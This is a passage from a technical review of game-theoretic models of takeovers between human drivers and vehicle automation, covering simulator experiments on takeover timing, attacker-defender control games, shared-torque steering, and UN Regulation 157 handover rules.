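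| | Car correctly suggests avoiding | Car correctly suggests carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver avoids** | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| **Driver carries on** | −3.96 | 2.77 |

The best decision depends on how often the car is right. Suppose it suggests carrying on and is right 90% of the time. Carrying on is worth 0.9 × 2.77 − 0.1 × 3.96 = 2.10, while avoiding is worth 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78, so the driver should accept the suggestion. If the car is right only 60% of the time, the values are 0.08 and 2.38, and the driver should override it. The two choices are equally good at an accuracy of about 79%, a threshold like those in the takeover games.

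The researchers then ran two simulator experiments with 54 participants each, who watched a monitor and answered with a key press. In the first, participants had no time limit and took 3.5 seconds on average. The value of their choices was 15.4% below the best possible, and they followed the car's suggestions more often when the car was more accurate. The second experiment imposed deadlines and fixed the car's accuracy at 90%.

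| Time to decide | Shortfall from the best possible value |
|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 24.4% |
| 1.5 seconds | 38.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 48.8% |

When they had little time, participants relied on simple rules. They followed the car's suggestion more often in the collision task and chose the cautious option more often when overtaking or choosing a route. One participant said they had no time to think and just pressed whatever the voice suggested.

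Drivers who have a few seconds to think behave roughly like the drivers in the game-theoretic models, but the modeled drivers make a choice every tenth of a second.

The experiments are an imperfect test. Zhang and colleagues scored the choices using average ratings from the survey, so a participant with unusual preferences would look irrational. Participants pressed a key, which involves none of the effort of resuming control, and never saw the consequences of their choices. The car also did not respond strategically, so the results do not show whether drivers anticipate what the automation will do, as players in a game must.

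In a follow-up experiment, eight people making similar decisions achieved 40.5% of the best possible value when a warning beep came before every suggestion, 29.0% with no beep, and 79.0% when the beep came only in situations where the earlier experiments had shown poor choices. One participant said that continuous beeping made them indifferent to it. The result fits the idea that each unnecessary alert makes later ones less effective, though eight people are too few to confirm it.

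### What realistic delays do to the takeover games

The override probability p can be misleading as a measure of how slow the driver is. If the driver tries to take over every 0.1 seconds and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the average number of attempts is 1/p, so the mean delay, including the successful attempt, is 0.1/p seconds. At p = 0.6 that is about 0.17 seconds. A mean delay of 3 seconds requires p to be about 0.033.

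A delay of 0.17 seconds is closer to the car's reaction time than to the driver's. In Wang and Zhou's recordings, the median time from the driver's first braking or steering to disengagement was 0.08 seconds. Nearly all of a three-second delay therefore passes before the driver brakes or steers, when the driver in the model has not yet attempted to take over.

Setting p to 0.033 also distorts the costs. The driver would make 30 attempts on average and incur the takeover cost h each time, which totals 10.5 for a single takeover when h is 0.35. Since 0.033 is far below the critical value of 0.636 in the one-variable example, an override would never be the best action. With steps of 2 seconds, the same three-second delay would give p = 0.67 and an override could be the best action, so the choice of step length alone could change the advice.

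Assuming independent attempts also gets the spread of the delays wrong. Under that assumption, the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean, and the shortest delay is always the most likely. The young drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds, but independent attempts with the same mean would give a standard deviation of 3.56 seconds.

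Longer steps make a one-step transfer more realistic, and the car could still update its steering every 0.1 seconds within a three-second step. Thirty linear updates in a row amount to one larger linear update, so the method for linear dynamics and quadratic costs would still work. But the automation would have to keep driving until the end of the step in which the driver accepted, whereas under the published rules the driver gets the wheel immediately. At 15 metres per second, the car would also travel 45 metres between decisions, and a driver with four seconds to respond would get only one chance to do so.

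A better remedy is a third control state, in which the driver prepares while the automation still drives. Preparation could have several stages, such as looking up, understanding the scene and choosing an action. In an invented example, each of these three stages has a one in nine chance of finishing in each 0.1-second step, so each takes 0.9 seconds on average. The table compares this with independent attempts with the same mean.

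| | Independent attempts | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Standard deviation | 2.65 s | 1.47 s |
| Driver in control within 0.5 s | 17% | 1% |
| Driver not in control after 4 s | 22% | 16% |
| Driver not in control after 7 s | 7% | 1% |

With three stages, the model's response times have a spread of about half their mean, as in the reading experiment, and very few drivers respond almost instantly. The model now gives different results for a four-second budget and a seven-second one. In the published games, control transfers in one step, so both budgets are more than enough.

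The preparing state would change when the automation should request a takeover. Suppose the road is easy for the next five seconds and then becomes too difficult for the automation, and that automated driving is the better option until then. If control transferred instantly, the best plan would be to hand over just before the difficult stretch. If preparation takes 2.7 seconds on average and sometimes more than 4, the automation has to request the takeover while the road is still easy. The designer would also need a longer horizon than the three seconds in the lane-keeping example.

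## When the driver and the automation want different things

A driver may care most about a smooth ride, while the designer has programmed the automation to stay close to the lane centre. The driver and the automation then no longer share a single objective, as the previous sections assumed they did. The first takeover games modelled the most extreme disagreement, in which the players are enemies.

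### FlipIt: a hidden contest

In the game FlipIt, a defender and an attacker compete for a resource such as a password or a server. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FLIPIT*, imagine that each has a button and a light. Pushing the button always takes the resource, and the light flashes only if the other player had it. Neither player can see the other's panel, so the only way to find out who is in control is to push. A player's score is the time spent in control minus a penalty for each push. If the penalty is one second, a player who holds the resource for 40 seconds and pushes ten times scores 30.

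Suppose both players push at regular intervals with random starting points, and each push subtracts one second from the defender's score or two from the attacker's. In equilibrium, the defender pushes every four seconds and the attacker every eight. The attacker keeps the resource for an average of two seconds after each push, which equals the two seconds subtracted for pushing. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the player who loses more per push always scores zero in this version. The attacker would do just as well by pushing less often or not at all, but the defender would then have a reason to push less often too.

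### FlipDyn: a visible contest over a moving system

In *FlipDyn*, where the resource is a moving system, Banik and Bopardikar let both players see who is in control and made the costs depend on the system's state. Let y be 1 if the defender acts and z be 1 if the attacker acts, and 0 otherwise. The attacker has control next if the relevant expression equals 1:

- (1 − y)z, if the defender has control now
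- 1 − y(1 − z), if the attacker has control now

FlipIt already had the rule that simultaneous moves cancel, but ties almost never happen when players can move at any instant. Ties are common in a game played in steps, so a player in control can use the rule to guard against a takeover.

Suppose the defender is in control. Let V be the cost-to-go if the attacker has control next minus the cost-to-go if the defender does. In this game, d is the defender's takeover cost and a is the attacker's. The defender minimizes the total and the attacker maximizes it, so the attacker's own cost counts as a reduction. Measured from the cost of both staying idle, the four outcomes are:

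| | Attacker idle | Attacker acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender idle** | 0 | V − a |
| **Defender acts** | d | d − a |

If V is larger than both d and a, no cell is stable, as in the opening example with the hijacked automation. Each player must therefore randomize so that the other is indifferent. If the defender is idle with probability b, an attack costs a and gains bV on average, so the attacker is indifferent when b = a/V. If the attacker attacks with probability q, guarding costs d and prevents an average loss of qV, so the defender is indifferent when q = d/V. The expected cost in equilibrium is d − ad/V.

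With V = 10, d = 2 and a = 1, the defender stays idle in 10% of steps and the attacker attacks in 20%. An attack succeeds in 2% of steps, and the expected cost is 1.8. If the cost of guarding, d, fell to 1, the defender would guard just as often, but the attacker would attack half as often.

When the stakes are higher, the defender idles less often and the attacker attacks less often. In one of Banik and Bopardikar's simulations, an attacker who gains control stops steering, and the error then grows by 10% per step. Over a long horizon the stakes, V, become very large, so the defender always guards and the attacker never attacks.

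*FlipDyn* states that this one-step game never has a deterministic equilibrium, but that is true only when V exceeds both takeover costs. *FlipDyn with Control* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2023) covers the other cases. If V is at most a, both players stay idle. If V is above a but no higher than d, the attacker attacks and the defender stays idle, because defending would save no more than it costs.

In the 2023 version, the players also choose how to steer and are penalized for the effort. Under the randomized equilibrium, the defender weighs steering effort against the next cost-to-go multiplied by 1 − ad/V², where ad/V² is the probability that control passes to the other player (2% in the example). The defender therefore puts slightly less effort into steering because it may be about to lose control.

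### Why partners can be predictable

An opponent can exploit a predictable player, but a partner with the same objective has no reason to. Partners never need to randomize their actions, because the team optimum is always an equilibrium.

In the earlier example with D = 0.6 and p = 0.4, there is a third equilibrium in which the automation makes a request 31% of the time and the driver acts 56% of the time. Its expected cost is 0.06 higher than when both stay idle and 0.11 higher than with a handoff.

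### One table for two sets of costs

A driver and an automation that mostly agree fall between enemies and perfect partners. In *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan model this case by giving each its own running, takeover and terminal costs. They set the override probability p to 1 here because the separate costs represent the mismatch in goals directly, so p no longer has to stand for it.

With two players and two control states, there are now four cost-to-go functions, each depending on the others. Banik and Hovakimyan simplify the choice of actions with a potential function, which assigns a single number to each cell of the table. When only one player changes its action, this number must change by exactly as much as that player's own cost. The cell with the lowest number is therefore an equilibrium, because a player who could reduce its own cost by leaving would also reduce the number, which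 is already at its minimum. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general result that every finite game of this kind, including games with many steps, has at least one deterministic equilibrium.

Suppose the human is driving. Let D₁ be the cost gap as the driver sees it and D₂ the gap as the automation's cost function measures it. Let h be the driver's own cost of acting and a the automation's own cost of acting. We can build the potential cell by cell, starting from 0 when both are idle:

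- If only the driver acts, the driver's cost rises by h, so that cell contains h.
- If only the automation acts, the automation's cost rises by a, so that cell contains a.
- If the automation then joins a driver who is already acting, its cost changes by D₂ + a, so the handoff cell contains h + a + D₂.
- If the driver instead joins an automation that is already acting, the driver's cost changes by D₁ + h, so the same cell contains h + a + D₁.

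The handoff cell can hold only one number, so a potential exists only if D₁ = D₂. Calling this common gap D gives:

| | Automation idle | Automation acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver idle** | 0 | a |
| **Driver acts** | h | h + a + D |

*Flip Co-op* subtracts h + a + D from every entry, which does not affect any comparison. The comparisons are the same as in the shared-cost game for state H, so the driver and the automation can still get stuck with both idle when a handoff would be better. (One of the paper's defining equations has h where a belongs, but its final table is correct.)

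### How much disagreement the condition allows

Suppose the driver's cost for the rest of the trip is 10 with the human driving and 4 with the automation driving, while the automation's costs are 106 and 100. The saving from automated driving is 6 for both, so the condition holds. The driver's h and the automation's a can also differ freely. If the automation's saving were 5 instead, the condition would fail.

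The condition also does not depend on how much each player minds the other's actions. *Towards An Analytical Framework for Dynamic Potential Games* (2023) gives the general form, in which each player's value must be a common term plus a term that depends only on what the others do. A driver who hates alerts fits this form, because the driver's own action does not change whether the automation sounds one.

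This can lead to a bad choice. Suppose D = −5 and h = a = 1, and each player also incurs a cost of 6 whenever the other acts. The handoff cell has a potential of −3, so the rule in *Flip Co-op* selects it. But both players staying idle is also an equilibrium, and the handoff costs each of them −5 + 1 + 6 = 2 more. Banik and Hovakimyan call the equilibria they select admissible, but this one is worse for both players.

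### When the driver decides alone

If the automation is driving and *p* is 1, the driver's action alone determines who drives next, so a request only adds *a* to the automation's cost.

The potential is then the sum of two separate terms, h − D₁ if the driver acts and a if the automation acts. It exists for any values of the two gaps because D₂ does not appear in it. The automation never makes a request, and the driver takes over when D₁ is at least h.

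This is mathematically convenient but leaves out an important kind of disagreement. Suppose the automation has detected a stopped car around the next bend, so D₂ is 50, while the driver cannot see it and puts D₁ at 0. In the model, the automation can do nothing to get the driver to take over. If p were below 1, a request could at least make an attempt more likely to succeed, but state A would then have a potential only if D₁ = D₂.

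### Comfort against lane accuracy

In the earlier lane-keeping example, the human steers sharply and the automation steers gently. In an invented case with the same steering styles, a driver who values comfort would rather let the automation drive, while an automation designed for lane accuracy has a lower cost when the human drives. The driver puts the rest of the trip at 10 under human control and 4 under automated control, and the automation puts them at 5 and 7. Each action costs the player who takes it 1. With the human at the wheel, the costs to the driver and the automation, in that order, are:

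| | Automation idle | Automation acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver idle** | 10, 5 | 10, 6 |
| **Driver acts** | 11, 5 | 5, 8 |

*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) uses a loop test for a potential. The players change their actions one at a time, going around the table in a loop, and we add up the changes in cost to whichever player moved. If a potential exists, the total must be zero. Here both players start idle. The driver acts (+1), the automation acts (+3), the driver returns to idle (+5) and the automation returns to idle (−1). The total is 8, which is the difference between the two gaps, −6 and +2.

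The game has no potential function, but checking the four combinations of actions shows that the only equilibrium is for both players to stay idle. Whichever one starts the trip in control therefore keeps it. If the driver starts in control, they would like a handoff, but the automation does better by declining. If the automation starts in control, the driver is content and stays idle, so the automation keeps driving even though its own cost would be lower with the human in control.

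If the preferences were reversed, the driver would override the automation immediately and never hand control back.

The published rule for state H uses only the driver's gap, which is harmless when the two gaps are equal. In this example, the rule prescribes a handoff because −6 + 1 + 1 is negative. The handoff raises the automation's cost from 5 to 8, so the resulting pair of actions is not an equilibrium.

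Disagreement alone does not force the players to randomize. Under the cooperative transition rules, a deterministic equilibrium always exists if each player's actions add to that player's own cost. In state H, for example, staying idle remains an equilibrium whatever the two gaps are. The hijacked automation in the opening example had to randomize because its actions raised the driver's cost, which the attacker counted as a gain.

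A potential is still useful when the driver and the automation disagree only slightly. *Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) extends the theory to games that only approximately have a potential, including team games with slightly different payoffs for each player. For a single takeover decision, suppose a designer builds the potential from the driver's gap and picks the cell where it is lowest. The driver cannot gain by leaving that cell, and the automation can gain at most the difference between the two gaps. If that difference is 0.1, the choice is close to an equilibrium. In the comfort example the difference is 8, which is too large for this guarantee to be useful.

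### Agreement has to last for the whole trip

*Flip Co-op* derives its condition for one step, but the condition has to hold at every step where the human might be driving. Suppose both players see a gap of 2 at the last decision, the driver's takeover cost is 1, and the automation's cost function does not count the driver's effort. The condition holds at this step, and if the automation is driving, the driver overrides.

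One step earlier, the driver's future cost includes the cost of that override, but the automation's does not. If we ignore running costs and the car's movement, starting the last step under automation instead of human control adds 1 to the driver's cost and nothing to the automation's. The gaps are now 1 and 0, so the difference in takeover costs breaks the condition here, although it did not at the last step.

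*Markov Population Potential Game* (2026) notes that a multi-stage game may have no potential even if every stage has one. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other although both would be better off cooperating. The one-shot version has a potential, but the multi-stage version does not. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, one way to avoid the problem is for the players' actions to have no effect on the next state. A takeover game cannot meet this condition, because the actions are meant to change who drives.

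Even a difference in overall cost levels can break the condition. In the earlier one-variable example, suppose the automation adds x² to its terminal cost, whoever is driving. The automation leaves the car further from the centre than the human does, so for x = 1 the automation's gap at the last decision rises by 0.8836 − 0.8281 = 0.0555, while the driver's stays the same.

The recursions printed for this part of *Flip Co-op* don't show the effect, because they leave out the steering factors and assume the car stays at the same distance from the centre. Banik and Hovakimyan drop the potential-game version in *Flip-Team*, where they say that partly misaligned objectives need different solution techniques.

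## Steering together: games of shared torque and gradual handover

In another family of games, the driver and the automation have separate objectives. Both apply torque, or turning force, to the steering wheel, and the car responds to the sum. Control passes gradually between them as one applies more torque and the other applies less. In their 2020 review, Wang and colleagues trace this use of game theory back to 2011.

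### Two costs and two steering laws

In these games the players choose how to steer, which the takeover games fix in advance. Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, describe the car with six numbers: its distance from the lane centre, its angle to the road, how fast that angle is changing, how much it slips sideways, and the angle and turning rate of the steering wheel. Let e be the difference between these numbers and their values on the target path, and let u₁ and u₂ be the torques of the driver and the automation. While the target stays constant, e changes at the rate

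Me + B(u₁ + u₂)

The matrix M describes how the car moves when nobody turns the wheel, and B describes the effect of torque. Each player minimizes its own cost:

- driver's cost = ½ ∫ (eᵀQ₁e + R₁u₁²) dt + ½ eᵀS₁e at the end
- automation's cost = ½ ∫ (eᵀQ₂e + R₂u₂²) dt + ½ eᵀS₂e at the end

The Q matrices set the penalties for errors along the way, the S matrices for errors at the end, and R₁ and R₂ for effort. Each player's objective function includes only its own effort, so the two functions differ even when both players have the same target.

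In the Nash equilibrium, both players steer in proportion to the errors:

- u₁ = −(1/R₁) BᵀP₁e
- u₂ = −(1/R₂) BᵀP₂e

The driver's cost-to-go is ½eᵀP₁e, and the automation's is ½eᵀP₂e. As in the takeover games, P₁ and P₂ come from a backward calculation, which here starts from S₁ and S₂. In continuous time it takes the form of a Riccati equation:

−dP₁/dt = MᵀP₁ + P₁M + Q₁ − P₁F₁P₁ − P₁F₂P₂ − P₂F₂P₁

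Here F₁ = BBᵀ/R₁ and F₂ = BBᵀ/R₂, and swapping the 1s and 2s gives the equation for P₂. The terms with M account for the car's own motion, Q₁ adds the current penalty, P₁F₁P₁ accounts for the driver's steering, and the last two terms account for the automation's. Each equation contains the other player's matrix, so engineers call them coupled, and a computer has to solve them together.

Shehmar and colleagues print only one of the last two terms. Their step-by-step version includes both, but with opposite signs. With one state variable, the two terms would cancel, and each player would plan as though it steered alone. The missing term and the opposite signs may be misprints.

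The players in this game don't choose between discrete actions, so one matrix per player gives the exact cost, regardless of the number of state variables. In the takeover games, computing the exact cost requires a growing set of matrices.

### Acting together or one after the other

An invented example shows how the players affect each other. Each player chooses once how far to push the car sideways, and the car moves by the sum of the pushes. Each tries to minimize the square of its own push plus the square of the car's final distance from that player's target.

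If both targets are one metre to the left, each player pushes 0.33 metres in the Nash equilibrium and the car moves 0.67. Both would be better off if each pushed 0.40, but each leaves part of the work to the other. Na and Cole include this kind of cooperative solution, called Pareto, among four ways to model a driver alongside collision-avoidance steering. If both players minimized the sum of their costs, 0.40 each would be the only equilibrium, so they could not get stuck in a worse one, as they can in the takeover games.

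In a Stackelberg game, one player leads by committing to an action first, knowing how the other will respond. The table shows what changes when the automation leads. Negative values mean a push to the right.

| Targets | Order of play | Driver's push | Automation's push | Car moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 m left | Simultaneous | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Both 1 m left | Automation leads | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
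| Driver 1 m left, automation straight ahead | Simultaneous | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Driver 1 m left, automation straight ahead | Automation leads | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

Leading lowers the automation's cost from 0.22 to 0.20 in both cases. When the targets agree, the automation does this by leaving more of the work to the driver, whose cost rises from 0.22 to 0.32. When the targets conflict, the automation resists less, and the driver's cost also falls, from 0.89 to 0.72.

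Yeravdekar (2020), in *Modelling Human-Automation Interactions in a Haptic Shared Control Framework*, simulated both kinds of game with a driver and an automation that had different target paths. When both held the wheel with the same stiffness, the Stackelberg solution may have followed the path better. In the example, having the automation lead brings the car closer to the driver's target path and takes it further from the automation's, so whether this improves path-following depends on which of the two paths is used to measure it.

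The driver can also overrule the automation by pushing harder. Suppose a cyclist is in the way, so the driver's penalty for missing the target is nine times larger. In simultaneous play the car then moves 0.82 metres instead of 0.33. But the automation's opposing push also grows, from 0.33 to 0.82, because that push is proportional to the car's distance from the automation's target. A smooth takeover therefore needs some way to weaken the automation.

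### Moving authority by changing the weights

A player with no penalty for errors has no reason to steer, since steering takes effort. Shehmar and colleagues use this to transfer control, extending earlier work by Ludwig and colleagues. They multiply the driver's error penalties by a number α and the automation's by 1 − α, then change α during the takeover. Changing α shifts the game's equilibrium, which determines both players' torques, whereas the blending weight λ scales torque directly.

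An α of 0.5 does not necessarily mean equal effort. In the one-decision example, each player's push is proportional to its penalty for missing a shared target. Shehmar and colleagues gave the automation a penalty of 5 for deviating from the target lane position. If a driver's penalty were 1, the driver would supply only a sixth of the total push at an α of 0.5.

A designer can reduce the automation's penalties in software but cannot set how much a driver cares about leaving the lane. A real driver might steer at full strength from the first moment or do nothing at all.

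Shehmar and colleagues compare six rules for α during a transition that runs from 3 to 8 seconds into a simulation. In the table below, s is the fraction of the transition completed, and the numbers are the driver's share of authority, using k = 1 and c = 3 as illustrative values.

| Rule | Formula for α | At 3 s | At 5.5 s | At 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 from the start of the transition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
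| Linear | s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal sharing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − 1.1))) | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−cs) | 0 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Adaptive | 1 − min(0.5 + k₁ × position error + k₂ × heading error, 1) | at most 0.5 | at most 0.5 | at most 0.5 |

The sigmoid should rise in an S shape, but the printed formula falls, and its midpoint is at 1.1 seconds, before the transition begins.

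The adaptive rule is Shehmar and colleagues' own proposal. They describe it as responding to both time and the driver's accuracy, but time does not appear in the formula. If the driver follows the path perfectly, the rule is the same as equal sharing. Any error gives authority back to the automation, so the driver never has more than half until the transition ends, when the driver's share jumps to 1. Equal sharing also ends with a jump, so both rules postpone the abrupt transfer that a gradual takeover should avoid.

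Another difficulty is that the printed algorithm assigns α to the automation, while the text assigns it to the driver. Under the algorithm, the linear rule would give the driver full control at 3 seconds, take it away by 8 seconds and then suddenly return it. The adaptive rule would withdraw help whenever the driver strayed from the path. The reported results fit the text better, because the step rule left the driver without assistance, as the text's definition implies.

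### What the lane-change simulations measured

To make the simulated drivers realistic, Shehmar and colleagues recorded ten people aged 23 to 32 as they followed a set path in a driving simulator. Each completed two practice runs and two recorded runs. The researchers fixed the penalty for effort at 1 and used regression to estimate each person's penalties for errors, since some drivers care more about their position in the lane and others about the car's heading.

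They then used these fitted drivers to simulate takeovers at 120 km/h in a single and a double lane change. In the single lane change, the target path moved 3.75 metres sideways to avoid an obstacle. The car covered about 167 metres during the five-second transition.

In the double lane change, equal sharing reduced the total error by 10.64% compared with the step rule. The paper reports that the adaptive rule had the lowest error, "further reducing the error by 14.44%", but doesn't make clear whether this is relative to the step rule or to equal sharing. In the first case, the adaptive rule reduced the error by only about 4% compared with equal sharing, and in the second, by about 24% compared with the step rule.

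The measure favours rules that keep the automation involved. It includes the square of the driver's steering angle, along with the errors in position and heading and the sideways slip, so a driver who steers less gets a better score. For one driver in the single lane change, steering input ranged from −2.0 to 1.9 under the step rule and from −0.9 to 0.9 under the adaptive rule. In the double lane change, it ranged from −3.2 to 2.1 under the step rule and from −1.8 to 1.0 under the adaptive rule. The driver's steering fell by roughly half, which is unsurprising when the automation keeps at least half of the authority for five seconds.

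The ten people in this study had been driving manually rather than taking over from automation, so their fitted penalties describe drivers who were already in the loop. Sun and colleagues criticize behaviour models that assume stable, nearly rational control, because a driver's mental state changes quickly in the first seconds after a takeover. Shehmar and colleagues leave tests of shared takeovers with human drivers to future work.

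### People who shared a takeover

*Automatisierte kooperative Transition einer Regelungsaufgabe zwischen Mensch und Maschine*, a German work that also uses games with changing weights, adds an estimate of how ready the driver is to take over. It reports several experiments with people in which this approach made transitions safer and improved performance.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues, in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested a simpler method on 32 drivers in a simulator. Their automation replayed an experienced driver's steering and pedal inputs, matched to the car's current position. After a takeover request, the participant either received full control or shared it with the automation, with the computer weighting their inputs equally. The car ahead braked at 9.8 metres per second squared, either one second after the request or, in urgent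 cases, at the same moment.

Sharing control increased the minimum time to collision in both ordinary (p = 0.024) and urgent cases (p = 0.044). It did not significantly reduce the time drivers spent dangerously close to a collision, and they generally braked later. Several drivers crashed in urgent cases while sharing control.

The averaging may have contributed to those crashes. If a driver brakes fully while the automation does not brake, equal weights produce only half the braking. Yeravdekar identifies a related danger in systems that mix inputs by computer, where the driver cannot overrule the automation if it sets the wrong weight. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation act on the same physical steering wheel, so the driver can feel the automation's torque and push against it.

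Zhou and colleagues also conclude that a higher mental workload under sharing is associated with worse safety. They divided the drivers by how sharing changed their minimum time to collision in urgent cases. It rose by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 drivers, changed by less than that for five, and fell by more than 0.2 seconds for one. That one driver's workload score was 18.67 points higher with sharing. The paper calls the difference from the other drivers significant, but a group of one has no measurable spread and is very weak evidence about drivers in general. Among the 26 who improved, the average workload rose by only 0.19 points.

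### Sharing the accelerator and brake

In a platoon, automated cars communicate by radio and may follow each other only half a second apart. A driver who takes over to leave the motorway may find the gap frightening and brake hard, with another car close behind. *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a controller for this situation, designed as a Stackelberg game in which the machine leads.

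The simulated driver aims for a larger gap and responds to the machine's command as well as to the car ahead. The machine predicts this response and plans its own accelerations to keep the platoon steady. It also receives the planned movements of the platoon car ahead, which the driver cannot see. The car then applies a weighted average of the two commands.

In the simulations, disturbances shrank as they passed down the platoon only if the driver's weight was below 32.7%. When the vehicle at the front braked hard, the cars avoided collisions if the weight was below 40%. The researchers therefore advise keeping the driver's weight below 30% until the gap is large enough, so the takeover must begin by opening the gap. They also report a reduction of up to 60% in the effect on traffic behind, but this figure compares full machine control (40 seconds of disturbance) with full human control (100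 seconds) and does not measure the benefit of a shared takeover.

The model also gives the driver the machine's acceleration command, which a real driver would not have. The computer mixes that command with the driver's own, so a person at the pedals would feel only the car's motion.

*Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) models a less predictable driver, who switches at random between finding the task easy and hard. The controller cannot observe this state perfectly. It adds its own acceleration to the driver's so that the car can move into a gap without disturbing the traffic behind. This is not a full game, because the driver does not anticipate what the controller will do.

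In 100 simulations with the driver alone, the speed disturbance in the car behind averaged 1.585 times that in the car in front. With shared control, the ratio fell to 0.857. In one run, the gaps became large enough for a lane change after 4.59 seconds with shared control, compared with 7.51 seconds with the driver alone. A version that penalized the automation for intervening took 5.98 seconds but let the driver do more.

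The advantage was less clear against a Level 2 system driving alone. In two simulated cases based on real traffic, that version of sharing made the lane change possible sooner, after 5.90 seconds instead of 7.17 and after 6.26 instead of 9.27. But the disturbance ratio was also higher, at 0.934 instead of 0.861 in one case and 0.936 instead of 0.648 in the other.

### When sharing helps and when it blurs responsibility

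*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of sharing with switching. In the study, 24 people drove a simulated car that travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and had to overtake slower traffic on a two-lane road. In every automated trial, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist. In the sharing condition, the driver and the automation could both apply torque throughout. In the switching condition, the automation disengaged when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton metres, and began to re-engage once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

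Drivers reacted sooner, had a longer minimum time to collision and used less peak torque with sharing than with switching. The difference in reaction time is hard to interpret, because the researchers measured it from opposing torques in the sharing condition and from the transfer of authority in the switching condition. Under sharing, passive resistance from a driver's hands as the wheel turned could have counted as a reaction. The longer minimum time to collision is better evidence that sharing helped.

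These drivers knew that the automation might fail and had been told to intervene. Sharing suits a takeover by such a driver, who is watching the road, is ready to steer and agrees with the automation about where the car should go. A planned takeover before a motorway exit could meet these conditions. A driver who is still reading cannot contribute useful torque, so the automation should keep full control until the driver is ready. Sharing is also risky in an emergency if the driver and the automation try to steer in different directions, because their torques partly cancel.

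Drivers' comments to George and colleagues show how sharing control can confuse responsibility. One participant felt only partly responsible because they could intervene but the automation could also finish the manoeuvre without them, and felt less responsible when the shared steering seemed to force the car into certain moves. Switching control also had this problem, as another participant felt less responsible when their hands were off the wheel. The researchers found no confirmed link between how responsible drivers felt and how often they intervened or how far they departed from the automation's path.

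In the takeover games, the control state always identifies one party as the driver. With shared torque, the car may follow a path that neither party chose. In the earlier example, one party aimed for a metre to the left, the other aimed straight ahead, and the car moved a third of a metre. George and colleagues recommend making it easy for drivers to intervene, showing what the automation intends to do and making clear who has authority. The simulator used by Zhou and colleagues did part of this: it announced shared driving aloud and marked it in amber on the dashboard. An announcement would not be enough for the adaptive rule of Shehmar and colleagues, because the driver's share changes with every error and the driver could only guess at it from the feel of the wheel.

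## Handover rules used in automated vehicles

In many countries, United Nations Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping sets the sequence a Level 3 car must follow from the takeover request to a stop. The regulation covers speeds up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

The current version of UN R157 took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks changes to the regulation, lists four later supplements on topics such as electromagnetic interference and records of aborted lane changes. Its summaries include no change to the handover times.

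### What sets off a takeover request

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". Problems on the road, in the car or with the driver can all trigger one.

| What happens | When the request must start |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as the motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before it if nobody responds |
| An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | On detection |
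| A failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation | On detection |
| The driver leaves the seat | After one second |
| The driver unbuckles the seat belt | At once |
| The driver seems unavailable | After at most 15 seconds of warnings |
| The driver brakes, accelerates or switches on an indicator | At once, if the input is clearly intentional |

To count as available, a driver must have given at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, moving the head deliberately or using a driving control. If the driver falls asleep, the car can take up to 45 seconds after the last sign to issue a takeover request, and then waits at least ten more seconds before it begins to stop. A driver absorbed in a film still blinks and moves, so they can count as available even if they are unaware of the road.

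The last row of the table has no counterpart in the takeover games. In those games, the human's attempt at one step does not affect whether the automation makes a request at the next step.

### From the request to the stop

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and shuts off films and other distractions on its own screens |
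| By 4 s | Strengthens the alert and adds a physical warning, such as vibration |
| 10 s or later | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre |
| Until it stops | Flashes its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared |

The automation keeps driving throughout the wait. It may slow down, but may stop only if the situation requires it, such as when something blocks the road. The wait must last at least ten seconds, and the regulation sets no maximum. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately.

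A driver can take over by switching the system off with a deliberate action, such as a double press, or by steering firmly enough, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. During a takeover request, the driver only needs to take hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that they are looking at the road or the mirrors or have turned their head towards the driving task.

Checking both the driver's hands and eyes is stricter than timing the first touch of the wheel, which some experiments use. But it cannot show that the driver has understood the scene because, as Feng noted, a driver may look up merely to comply.

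After the takeover, the car is not allowed to switch automatically to another system that keeps steering or controlling the speed, but it may gradually withdraw some corrective steering while the driver gets used to the wheel again. This gradual withdrawal is the only part of the handover sequence that resembles the shared steering described in the previous section.

If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car tries to stop in the safest place it can reach. Any system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, for instance to get to the hard shoulder. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing. Once it has stopped, the automation switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until the engine is restarted.

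### Working back from the exit

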